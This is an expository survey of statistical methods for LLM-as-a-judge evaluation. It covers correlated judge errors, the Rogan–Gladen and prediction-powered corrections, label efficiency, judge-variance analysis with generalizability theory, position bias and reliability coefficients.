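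More raters don't help if they all make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language-model judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A label-error model given only those votes would assign a probability near 1 to 51 wrong answers. Most extensions of Dawid and Skene's model still assume independent errors, according to the survey in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024). *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) drops this assumption and adds a term for each pair of judges that tend to vote alike whatever the true label is. This should help when some judges are near-copies of others, but it can't do much about an error that every rater makes, because the votes look the same as agreement on the correct label.

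Adding a language model to the human side of the comparison can make the problem worse. Li and colleagues used Claude as a second rater when they re-examined disputed benchmark labels, and they caution that such a rater may fail in the same ways as the judges under study. Its agreement with the human annotator is therefore not evidence that it is independent of those judges.

A panel can measure shared errors directly by adjudicating a random sample of answers and counting how many annotator errors the grader repeats. In the running example, a sample of 200 answers would contain about 20 annotator errors. If the grader's errors are independent of the annotators' errors, it should repeat one or two of them. If it repeats eight, its accuracy is probably nearer 87% than 94%. The panel has to examine every answer in the sample, because adjudicating only the disagreements between the annotators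 and the grader would miss all eight.

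## Correcting a benchmark score for grader error

Researchers who have measured their grader's sensitivity and specificity can use them to correct the benchmark score. The calculation is simple, but the corrected score is much more uncertain than the raw one. Sometimes the researchers would have learned more by ignoring the grader and having people label a random sample of outputs.

### Why the raw score is biased

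The raw score p is the share of outputs that the grader accepts. It includes correct outputs that the grader rightly accepts and incorrect ones that it lets through. If the true share of correct outputs is θ, then on average

$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \theta) = (1 - \text{specificity}) + J\theta$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, illustrate this with a grader that has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. Its J is 0.60, so p = 0.30 + 0.60θ:

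| True score | Raw score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 42% |
| 60% | 66% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 100% | 90% |

The grader wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones, so the raw score is right only when a model's true accuracy is 75%. At that accuracy, each type of error affects 7.5% of all outputs, and the two cancel out. Models below 75% score too high, and models above it score too low. The errors also shrink differences between scores, so a 10-point improvement in true accuracy raises the raw score by only 6 points.

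In simulations with 1,000 graded outputs, Lee and colleagues found that the usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true score, except at a few values where the two kinds of error happened to cancel.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a solution in 1978. It solves the equation above for θ:

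$$\hat\theta = \frac{p - (1 - \text{specificity})}{J} = \frac{0.66 - 0.30}{0.60} = 0.60$$

The subtraction removes the 30% that the grader would accept even if every output were incorrect. Dividing by J then restores the compressed scale to its full range of 0 to 100%. The same formula gives the corrected HallOumi score of 56.7%.

The formula can produce impossible values. In the example, a raw score of 27% would give −5%, which Lee and colleagues cut off at zero. If J is 0, the score can't be corrected, because every model would get the same raw score.

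Lee and colleagues also extend the correction to grades with several levels. A matrix replaces the two error rates and shows how often outputs of each true grade receive each possible grade. Inverting it gives the corrected distribution. They simulated 1,000 papers on a six-step scale with a grader that avoids extremes. The grader gave "weak accept" to about 312 papers when the true number was 250, and the correction brought this down to about 265. For the rare "strong accept", the true count was 50, the raw count 43 and the corrected count 57, so the corrected count was as far off as the raw one. The calibration set had 200 papers, which is small for estimating a matrix with 36 cells.

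### How uncertain the corrected score is

The corrected score inherits uncertainty from the graded outputs and from both error rates. Suppose the grader scored n outputs, and the calibration set contains $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ incorrect outputs according to the gold labels. Writing $q_1$ for sensitivity and $q_0$ for specificity, the variance is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

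With 2,000 graded outputs and 100 gold labels in each class, the terms in the example are:

| Source of uncertainty | Term in brackets | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, from 2,000 graded outputs | 0.66 × 0.34 / 2,000 = 0.000112 | 14.5% |
| Specificity, from 100 incorrect outputs | 0.40² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 100 = 0.000336 | 43.5% |
| Sensitivity, from 100 correct outputs | 0.60² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 100 = 0.000324 | 42.0% |

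The variance terms add up to 0.000772. Dividing by J² (0.36) and taking the square root gives a standard uncertainty of 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points, so the corrected score's 95% interval runs from 51% to 69%. A project that counted only the sampling error from the graded outputs would report the raw score with a standard uncertainty of 0.011. Its 95% interval would run from 64% to 68% and miss the true score of 60%.

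Grading more outputs would barely reduce the standard uncertainty, because most of it comes from the gold labels. Even with an unlimited number of graded outputs, it would be 4.3 points.

The division by J² arises because the correction turns an error of one point in the raw score into an error of 1/J points, here 1.7. If the sensitivity and specificity were both 0.60, J would be 0.20 and every such error would grow fivefold. The same 2,000 graded outputs and 200 gold labels would then give a standard uncertainty of 18 points, which is too large for nearly any purpose.

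Correction can even make a score worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner showing that the corrected estimate sometimes has a larger average error than the raw one. This happens in the running example if the true score is 70%. The raw score is then 72% on average, and its typical error, counting both bias and chance, is 2.2 points. The corrected score has no bias but a typical error of 4.5 points. However, nobody knows beforehand that the true score is near 75%, where the grader's errors cancel out. The corrected score at least comes with an interval that reflects what the team knows.

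Fiedler recommends reporting J with its own confidence interval before trusting any correction. In one case from the paper, the model Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. For one evaluated model's answers, J was 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. Because the interval includes 0, the labels are consistent with a useless grader.

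Rankings can suffer too. Lee and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers, to rank six models by their win rates. They then tried to recover the ranking with a judge, using 10% of the votes for calibration, and repeated this with 100 random splits of the data:

| Judge | Calibration share | Ranking right, raw | Ranking right, corrected |
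|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

With GPT-4.1, the raw ranking was already mostly right, and a correction based on few labels added noise that outweighed the bias it removed. Correction can change the models' order only when each model gets its own correction, with its own random error, because a single correction for all six scales every score by the same factor.

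A project can reduce the uncertainty by choosing which outputs to label. Choi and colleagues show that the best ratio of correct to incorrect outputs is

$$\theta\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)} : (1-\theta)\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}$$

In the example this is 0.180 to 0.183, so the even split was nearly ideal. If 20% of outputs were correct, the best split of 200 labels would be 28 correct outputs and 172 incorrect ones. But a team can't know which outputs are correct until people have labelled them. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot, for instance ten outputs of each kind, to roughly estimate the error rates.

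### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that doesn't need the grader's sensitivity or specificity and also works for scores on a scale. Suppose a grader has scored 2,000 outputs. People label another 200 random outputs from the same source, and the grader scores those too.

1. Average the grader's verdicts on the 2,000 outputs. It accepts 66%.
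2. Find the grader's mean error on the 200 labelled outputs. It accepts 137 of them and people accept 126, so it is too high by 11/200, or 5.5 points.
3. Subtract the mean error from the average. The estimate is 66% − 5.5%, or 60.5%.

The standard uncertainty has one part for each average:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the verdicts}}{2{,}000} + \frac{\text{variance of the errors}}{200}}$$

The second part dominates, so the method works well when the grader's errors vary less than the human labels. If the grader chose each grade by coin toss, the variance of its errors would be about twice that of the labels, and the interval would be about 1.4 times as wide as one from the 200 labels alone.

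Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this weakness by adding a weight λ. Their estimate starts from the human average on the labelled sample, which is 126/200, or 63%:

$$\hat\theta = 0.63 + \lambda\,(0.66 - 0.685)$$

The grader accepted 68.5% of the labelled sample (137 of 200) but only 66% of the larger set. This suggests that the sample contains a slightly higher share of correct outputs than the larger set, so the human average is probably a little high. The weight λ determines how much the estimate is adjusted for this, from λ = 0, which gives the human average, to λ = 1, which gives the earlier 60.5%. The method chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance, based on how closely the grader's verdicts follow the labels in the sample. Here λ is 0.56, which gives an estimate of 61.6%.

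PPI++ gives a useless grader a weight λ near 0, so it is essentially never worse than using the labels alone. That guarantee holds for large samples. With a few dozen labels, the estimate of λ is rough, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* adds a step that pulls it towards a more stable value.

### Which method to use

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive variances for all these methods when the labelled outputs are a random sample. For the running example, with a true score of 60%, 2,000 outputs that only the grader has scored and 200 labelled ones, their formulas give:

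| Method | Standard uncertainty | Random human labels that would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 3.5 points | 200 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.7 points | 108 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.2 points | 241 |
| PPI++ | 2.8 points | 308 |

Rogan–Gladen does worst on the same data because it uses only the grader's error rates from the labelled sample. It does not use the share of that random sample that people accepted, which is the project's most direct evidence about θ. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in this setting unless the grader is perfect. PPI++ with the best weight reaches the lowest possible variance.

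They also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, and a random tenth of the votes served as labels. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with plain prediction-powered inference, and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen, whose intervals at their widest covered almost every possible win rate.

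This result is weaker evidence for PPI++ than it looks, because the judges, whose J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, seem to have added nothing. A tenth of the votes is 41 to 49 labels, and by the standard formula those labels alone would give an interval at most 0.24 to 0.26 wide.

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a better outcome on R-Judge, a benchmark about safety risks in the behaviour of AI agents. The judge's raw score was off by about 13 points. Corrected intervals contained the true value as often as they should and were 16% to 20% narrower than intervals from the labels alone. Narrowing the intervals that much by adding labels would require 42% to 56% more of them.

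The advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that it works even when the share of correct outputs differs between the calibration set and the benchmark. It assumes only that the grader accepts correct outputs at the same rate in both sets, and incorrect outputs at the same rate in both sets. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the grader's mean error is the same in both, and the mean error depends on the share of correct outputs. Suppose the project in the example uses an old calibration set in which half the outputs are correct. On that set the grader wrongly accepts 15% of all outputs and wrongly rejects 5%, for a mean error of 10 points. Prediction-powered inference would give 66% − 10%, or 56%, while Rogan–Gladen would still give 60%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation, where only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased as the share of correct outputs in the calibration set ranged from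 25% to 75%.

Rogan–Gladen assumes that the grader's error rates are the same on the new outputs as on the calibration set. If the grader favours long answers and the new outputs are longer, its error rates will change and the corrected score will be biased. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the rates separately for short and long responses. The rates can also differ between evaluated models, so reusing one calibration set for several models is risky.

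So a project that can label a random sample of the outputs it wants to score should do so and use PPI++. Rogan–Gladen is for projects that have only an existing calibration set and good reason to believe the grader's error rates carry over to the new outputs.

### Limiting the error rates

A third approach, maximum likelihood, estimates θ, sensitivity and specificity together by finding the values that make the observed counts most probable. It uses both the labelled and unlabelled outputs. Chen and colleagues show that, for yes/no verdicts, it is as precise as PPI++ in large samples, but with few labels it can produce implausible error rates.

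*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the search to values inside a 75% credible interval for each error rate, computed from the labelled outputs. In the example, people accepted 126 outputs. If the grader accepted 113 of those, the search allows only sensitivities between about 0.86 and 0.92. With fewer labels, the interval is wider.

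A 75% interval misses the true rate a quarter of the time, so the method introduces some bias in exchange for less variance. In the paper's experiments, its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than other methods that treat all outputs alike. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates for each group had a mean squared error up to about 30% lower than the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

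These are best cases, and 9% is about what a project would gain from 10% more labels. The grouping seems to matter more than the restriction. If a judge is reliable when confident and poor otherwise, using a single pair of error rates discards that information.

### Labelling in practice

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends having people label a random sample, because a sample of interesting or doubtful cases would skew the estimate of the grader's average error. It advises collecting at least 30 labels per system, and its software does not compute a correction from fewer than 15. It also recommends tuning the grader on separate data, because tuning it on the labelled sample would make its error there unusually low and the correction too small.

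*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* also advises correcting the score no matter how well the grader agrees with people. In its constructed example, the scores from a judge that rewards length had an intraclass correlation of 0.83 with human scores, but they did not show a true improvement of 1.5 points out of 25. In simulations with numerical scores, the risk of declaring a false difference between two systems was highest where agreement was nearly perfect. This is probably because a grader with little random error produces narrow intervals, so even a small systematic error looks significant. For yes/no verdicts, the risk falls as kappa rises, but at a kappa of 0.81 it could still be 37% instead of the intended 5%.

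### When a grader saves human labels

Every correction requires human labels, so the project could have used them to estimate the score directly. With PPI++, the gain from adding the grader depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and the labels. If people label $N_{\text{lab}}$ of N outputs, the result is as precise as one from

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - N_{\text{lab}}/N\right)}$$

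human labels alone. The grader in the running example has a ρ² of 0.385, which is how 200 labels come to be worth 308. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* suggests 0.4 as the lowest ρ² worth aiming for, because in its simulations the labels were then worth about 1.5 times their number. Below 0.2 the benefit is too small to justify the grader.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, rearranges the relation to find how many human labels a study needs. Suppose a project wants the precision of 200 human labels and its judge has a ρ² of 0.70. If the judge grades 2,000 outputs, people need to label only 65. Having the judge grade more outputs can't reduce this number below 200 × (1 − 0.70), or 60.

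Kim also considers judges that are better on some kinds of outputs than others. With 500 outputs where ρ² is 0.80 and 500 where it is 0.30, as few as 94 labels (33 of the first kind and 61 of the second) can match 200. Labelling both kinds at the same rate would take about 101. The reduction is modest, at most 12.9% across the cases Kim studied. The plan also depends on a guess at ρ², usually from a pilot study.

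The conditions are much stricter for Rogan–Gladen. Lee and colleagues calculate when it beats direct labelling, assuming the judge can grade unlimited outputs. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 0.854 on both, and at that minimum the correction only breaks even when the true score is 50%. With 0.90 on both, the correction needs fewer labels than direct labelling for true scores between 17% and 83%. Direct labelling is hard to beat near 0% or 100% because a small random sample is already precise there. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of responses to instructions, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

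Choi and colleagues tested this more widely with questions that have answer keys. Eight models answered 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, and each then judged the answers of the other seven without seeing the key. This produced 56 pairs of evaluated model and judge. For each pair the team computed the *label efficiency*, the number of labels needed for direct labelling divided by the number needed to calibrate the judge, at the same precision:

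$$\frac{\theta(1-\theta)\,J^2}{\left[\theta\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)} + (1-\theta)\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}\right]^2}$$

A value above 1 means that the judge saves labels. The running example has a value of 0.65.

Only 6 of the 56 pairs had an efficiency above 1. The highest was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much weaker model. On MMMU-Pro, where the questions include images, no pair exceeded 1. GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of correct answers there but also 40% of incorrect ones.

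High accuracy did not guarantee high label efficiency. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but its label efficiency was 0.25, so calibrating it would take four times as many labels as estimating the score directly. Because GPT-5.5 answers about 81% of the questions correctly, a judge that accepted every answer would be right about 81% of the time. A judge that accepts 95% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones would fit both of Claude's figures, yet its J would be only 0.35.

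Choi and colleagues also counted the cost of running the judge. For the best pair, the judge saves money only if a human label costs more than about $0.09. For the other five pairs where the judge saves labels, the threshold ranges from $0.34 to $21.55. For the remaining 50 pairs, the judge doesn't save any labels, so it can't save money at any label price.

The calculation favors the judges by assuming unlimited graded outputs and an ideal mix of correct and incorrect answers in the calibration set, without counting the labels spent on finding those answers. But it also assumes a Rogan–Gladen-type correction, which works against the judges and matters more. With PPI++, the judge that accepts 95% of correct and 60% of incorrect answers would have a ρ² of about 0.19, and each label would be worth up to 1.2 labels instead of a quarter of one. The result of 6 in 56 is therefore a strong argument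 against using Rogan–Gladen to save labels, but a weaker one against using judges. Even so, saving a fifth of the labels may not justify the extra work, and the savings have a proven limit when the evaluated model is at least as capable as the judge.

### What correction cannot do

All these methods treat the gold labels as correct. Suppose annotators accept 70% of a chatbot's answers, but an expert panel would accept only 60%. Correction will move the grader's score towards 70%, and adding more labels from the same annotators will make that estimate more precise but no closer to 60%. If the raw score was 62%, correction would move it further from the panel's 60%. The confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for errors in the gold labels.

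The labels also have to cover the criteria that the benchmark scores. The published check for HealthBench leaves out the conversation-specific criteria, so a project would need new labels for them.

Finally, correction applies only to averages. In the running example, the grader accepts 1,320 of 2,000 outputs. The corrected score implies that about 240 of those are incorrect and that the grader has rejected about 120 correct ones, but it can't be used to identify them. A developer who wants to find and fix the failures, or to filter out bad answers before users see them, still needs a better grader.

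## How scores vary with the judge, the prompt and the repeat

An automated judge's score comes from one model and one wording of the prompt, usually run once. Another run or a different choice of model or wording could produce a noticeably different score if the judge gives different verdicts when rerun, if rewording the prompt changes its verdicts, if some judges are harsher than others, or if judges favour different evaluated models.

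### Asking the same judge again

A language model normally picks each word at random from its predicted probabilities, so it can give different verdicts on the same input. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but the figure exceeded 20% for more than a quarter of the pairs. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and shuffled their order between trials, so verdicts on an ordinary benchmark are probably steadier.

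Judges score much more consistently across repeated runs when the temperature is near zero. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) ran judges five times on the same 100 samples and got a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.89 at a temperature near zero and 0.39 at 0.7.

Caching can also make judges look more consistent than they are. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) repeated a large set of judgments, and at first 99.8% of the repeats were identical because the service that relayed the requests had returned stored copies of the earlier responses.

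### Rewording the prompt

Subasic and colleagues also gave each judge five versions of its prompt, which annotators had rated as describing much the same task. Kappa across the versions averaged 0.40, ranging from 0.26 for the overall quality of a dialogue to 0.69 for whether the evidence supports an answer. The paper also gives a lower overall figure, 0.24. Ten human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

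Two wordings of a prompt can produce different verdicts by chance alone. To allow for this, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, had 25 judges grade 880 items four times each, twice with each of two wordings. If a judge agrees with itself on 97% of items under one wording and on 90% across the two, rewording has lowered its agreement by 7 points. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, but the drop passed the paper's threshold for practical importance on only two. The drop was about three times as large for coherence ratings from 1 to 5 as for any task with two possible answers. An erratic judge can show a small drop simply because its agreement is already low when the wording stays the same, so *JudgeSense* doesn't interpret results where that agreement is below 90%.

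The choice of judge usually matters more than the choice of prompt. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the judge's identity explained 8.7% of the variance in scores, while the prompting strategy explained 1.2%. The combination of the two explained another 5.6%, so a prompting strategy that works for one judge may fail for another.

### Harsh judges and partial judges

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five language models answer the 80 questions in MT-Bench, then grade everyone's answers, including their own, from 1 to 10. Each column shows one judge's average scores:

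| Evaluated model | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 |
| GPT | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| Llama | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |
| Average | 7.96 | 8.79 | 7.55 | 8.99 | 7.79 |

The bottom row shows each judge's severity. As a judge, Gemini gives scores that average 1.4 points higher than GPT's for the same answers. The judges differ in more than severity, which alone would leave the gaps between evaluated models the same in every column. Claude scores Gemini 2.7 points above Qwen, while Qwen gives the two the same score. Statisticians call this an *interaction* between the evaluated model and the judge. Some of it looks like self-preference, since Qwen ties for first place when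 it grades itself and comes last under every other judge.

Severity also depends on the task. Gemini is the most lenient judge here, but it was one of the harshest on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health support conversations. (It can also change between versions of one judge.)

### Generalizability theory

*Generalizability theory*, which educational researchers developed for exams, estimates a separate variance for each of these sources. Classical test theory puts all measurement error into a single term, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains. The separate estimates come from data in which every judge scores every evaluated model on every item, preferably more than once.

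When two evaluated models face the same items and judges, the difficulty of the items and the severity of the judges affect both scores equally and cancel in a comparison. The error variance that remains in each model's average is

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma_{mj}^2}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma_{mij}^2}{n_i n_j} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_j n_r}$$

Here n is the number of items (i), judges (j) or repeats (r). The term σ²ₘᵢ arises because models do better on different items, and σ²ₘⱼ because judges favour different models. σ²ₘᵢⱼ covers combinations of all three, and σ²ₑ is noise between repeats. If σ²ₘ is the variance of the real differences between models, the reliability of a comparison is

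$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_\delta^2}$$

By convention, researchers often want at least 0.8.

Suppose σ²ₘ is 0.30 and the four error variances, in the order of the formula, are 0.60, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.20. With one run:

| Items | Judges | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.020 + 0.100 + 0.013 + 0.007 = 0.140 | 0.68 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.002 + 0.100 + 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.104 | 0.74 |
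| Unlimited | 1 | 0.100 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.020 + 0.050 + 0.007 + 0.003 = 0.080 | 0.79 |

Adding items shrinks every term except σ²ₘⱼ/nⱼ. A judge that favors one model will still favor it after reading more answers, so reliability with a single judge cannot exceed σ²ₘ/(σ²ₘ + σ²ₘⱼ), here 0.75. Adding a second judge on the original 30 items raises reliability more than adding any number of items with one judge.

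### The single-judge ceiling

The algebra was familiar, but Anand was apparently the first to measure this ceiling for AI benchmarks. The study uses 350,000 judgments. Nine judges scored 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) three times from 0 to 5, on items from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. A fourth set consisted of items that Anand had screened for how well they separate systems. Three of the judges were there to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a duplicate of another judge served by a different provider. Anand therefore treats the results for the other six as the main ones:

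| Items from | Ceiling, nine judges | Judges needed for 0.8 | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Screened set | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |

(The numbers of judges assume 30 items and three repeats.)

LLM judging looks much better when three judges that few people would use are removed, so a reliability figure is hard to interpret without knowing which judges it covers. MT-Bench's figure of 0.798 is just short of 0.8, but the gap is too small to matter given the 95% interval of 0.68 to 0.87.

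The scoring instructions also matter. Anand had used the same generic instructions for all four sets. On matched data with eight judges, switching MT-Bench to its own template, which has a scale of 1 to 10 and reference answers for some categories, raised its ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 (coincidentally the same figure as above). The number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3.

These ceilings are for systems of very different ability, from 2024 models to current ones. Systems of similar ability are much harder to separate. Anand calculates that one judge would put two systems ranked next to each other in the true top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time.

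The limit applies to human judges too. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human ratings, Anand measured the ratio of the interaction to the size of the real differences between systems. It was 0.07 to 0.13 for language-model judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. This result covers only one aspect of one old summarization task, but it suggests that replacing a language-model judge with a single person would often make comparisons less reliable.

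For a fixed budget, Anand recommends adding judges before adding repeats. With 120 judgments per system on MT-Bench, the best plan is 30 items, four judges and one run.

### Pairwise comparison and position bias

In Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge normally picks the better of two answers instead of giving a score. Anand tested this format by having four judges compare answers from 12 systems with GPT-4o-mini's on 24 items, with each pair shown in both orders. The single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986, with an interval of 0.934 to 1.000 based on the 11 systems with complete data. Without the oldest models, the ceiling was still above 0.95.

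A likely reason is that judges use a rating scale differently. In the MT-Bench table, Qwen's scores all lie between 7.87 and 8.02, while Claude's run from 5.99 to 8.68. Two judges could rank every answer identically and still disagree about the size of the gaps, which a pairwise verdict doesn't record. The pairwise test was small and used fewer judges, so the exact gain over rating scales is uncertain. But even the low end of the pairwise test's interval is above the ceiling Anand measured for scores on any of the four item sets.

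Pairwise judging introduces *position bias*. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This advantage varied between systems, reaching 25 points for one, so it doesn't cancel out in a ranking. Yagubyan found that the bias also varies between judges. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured the first position on 72% of questions, while GPT-4.1-mini's did so on 59%, which is compatible with no bias. Showing the judge every pair in both orders and averaging the results corrects for the bias but doubles the number of judgments.

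### Are published improvements large enough to detect?

Anand also calculated the *minimum detectable difference*, the smallest gap between two systems that would be statistically significant:

$$\text{MDD} = 1.96\sqrt{2\sigma_\delta^2}$$

In the numerical example, with 30 items and one judge, an observed difference must be at least 1.04 points to reach significance. A true difference of that size would reach significance only about half the time.

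With one judge and the benchmarks' usual numbers of items, the smallest detectable improvement was between 0.41 and 1.24 points on the 0–5 scale. The median of 60 improvements that Anand collected from published papers was 0.28 points. All 17 of those on MT-Bench were smaller than that benchmark's detectable minimum of 0.54. For win rates, the median of 53 published improvements was 7.0 points, and 37 of them were below the detectable minimum of about 10.

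The improvements may still be real. The smallest detectable difference in scores was estimated using generic instructions and the nine-judge panel, whose weaker members raise it. The estimate also assumes that the two systems are as different as any two in the study. Many papers compare a model with a modified version of itself, and a judge biased toward one is probably biased toward the other, so smaller differences would be detectable. Still, the results show that a gain of 0.2 points from one judge is weak evidence that other judges' scores would also rise.

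Readers often can't check for themselves. Anand drew a sample from 628 papers and found 227 that used a judge to compare systems. A language model recorded what each paper disclosed:

| Disclosure | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the judge model | 91.2% |
| Number of items | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Exact version of the judge | 38.8% |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
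| Control for the order of answers | 15.9% |

A person who coded 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers gave the same answers 88% of the time. Agreement was lowest on the exact version of the judge, which the person found in 73% of those papers and the model in 53%.

### Why other studies blame different sources

CyclicJudge attributes more than 94% of the variance in a benchmark score to differences between judges when a single judge grades one answer per question. For GPT-5.2's score on MT-Bench, the judge contributes a variance of 0.339, the choice of questions contributes 0.008 (0.634 divided by 80 questions), and everything else contributes another 0.008.

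Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*. They asked three AI products questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, collected three sets of responses from each, and graded every set three times. Regrading the same responses moved a product's score by a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.18 percentage points, while collecting new responses moved it by 0.25 to 0.45.

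The two studies are compatible because they let different things vary. Shaik and colleagues always used the same panel of three judges, so their figures include noise between repeats but not the effect of judges' severity or partiality. Their advice to spend money on new responses instead of regrading old ones is sound, and Anand's data also support a single run. But a different panel might give different scores, since one of the three judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was stricter than the other two.

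The small repeat noise is also consistent with Yagubyan's unstable verdicts, because Shaik and colleagues averaged 5,414 yes/no verdicts per product. One would expect a standard deviation of 0.15 points if each verdict independently had about a 1.2% chance of differing from its usual value. A few borderline verdicts could be much more likely to change without much effect on the average.

CyclicJudge's 94% and Anand's ceiling also measure different things. Zhu and colleagues analyse one evaluated model at a time, so what they call a judge's offset includes both its severity and its partiality. The 25 averages in their MT-Bench table let us separate the two. About 60% of the offset variance is severity that applies to all five models and would cancel in a comparison, and about 40% is partiality (the interaction between judge and model). The same averages imply a single-judge ceiling of roughly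 0.57, close to Anand's 0.600 for nine judges. Five models and five judges are too few for a precise estimate, but the two datasets seem to agree.

### Reliability statistics that describe the responses

Some reliability statistics need only one judge, one run and no human labels. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that they can't measure the judge. A common one for yes/no checklists is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20. For K criteria it is

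$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum p(1-p)}{s^2}\right)$$

where p is the share of responses that meet a criterion and s² is the variance of the total scores.

Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 180 short answers against ten criteria each. The answers were constructed, so the correct verdicts were known. The judge got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong and had a KR-20 reliability of 0.5223. The correct verdicts themselves had a KR-20 of 0.5231, so a perfect judge would also have scored only 0.52.

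KR-20 depends on how much the responses differ in quality. With ten criteria that are each met half the time, the sum in the formula is 2.5. If the total scores have a variance of 4.7, KR-20 is 0.52. If all the responses are equally good and differ only by chance, the variance is 2.5 and KR-20 is 0, even for a judge that makes no mistakes. In Zhu's simulations, changing only the spread in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 at the same error rate.

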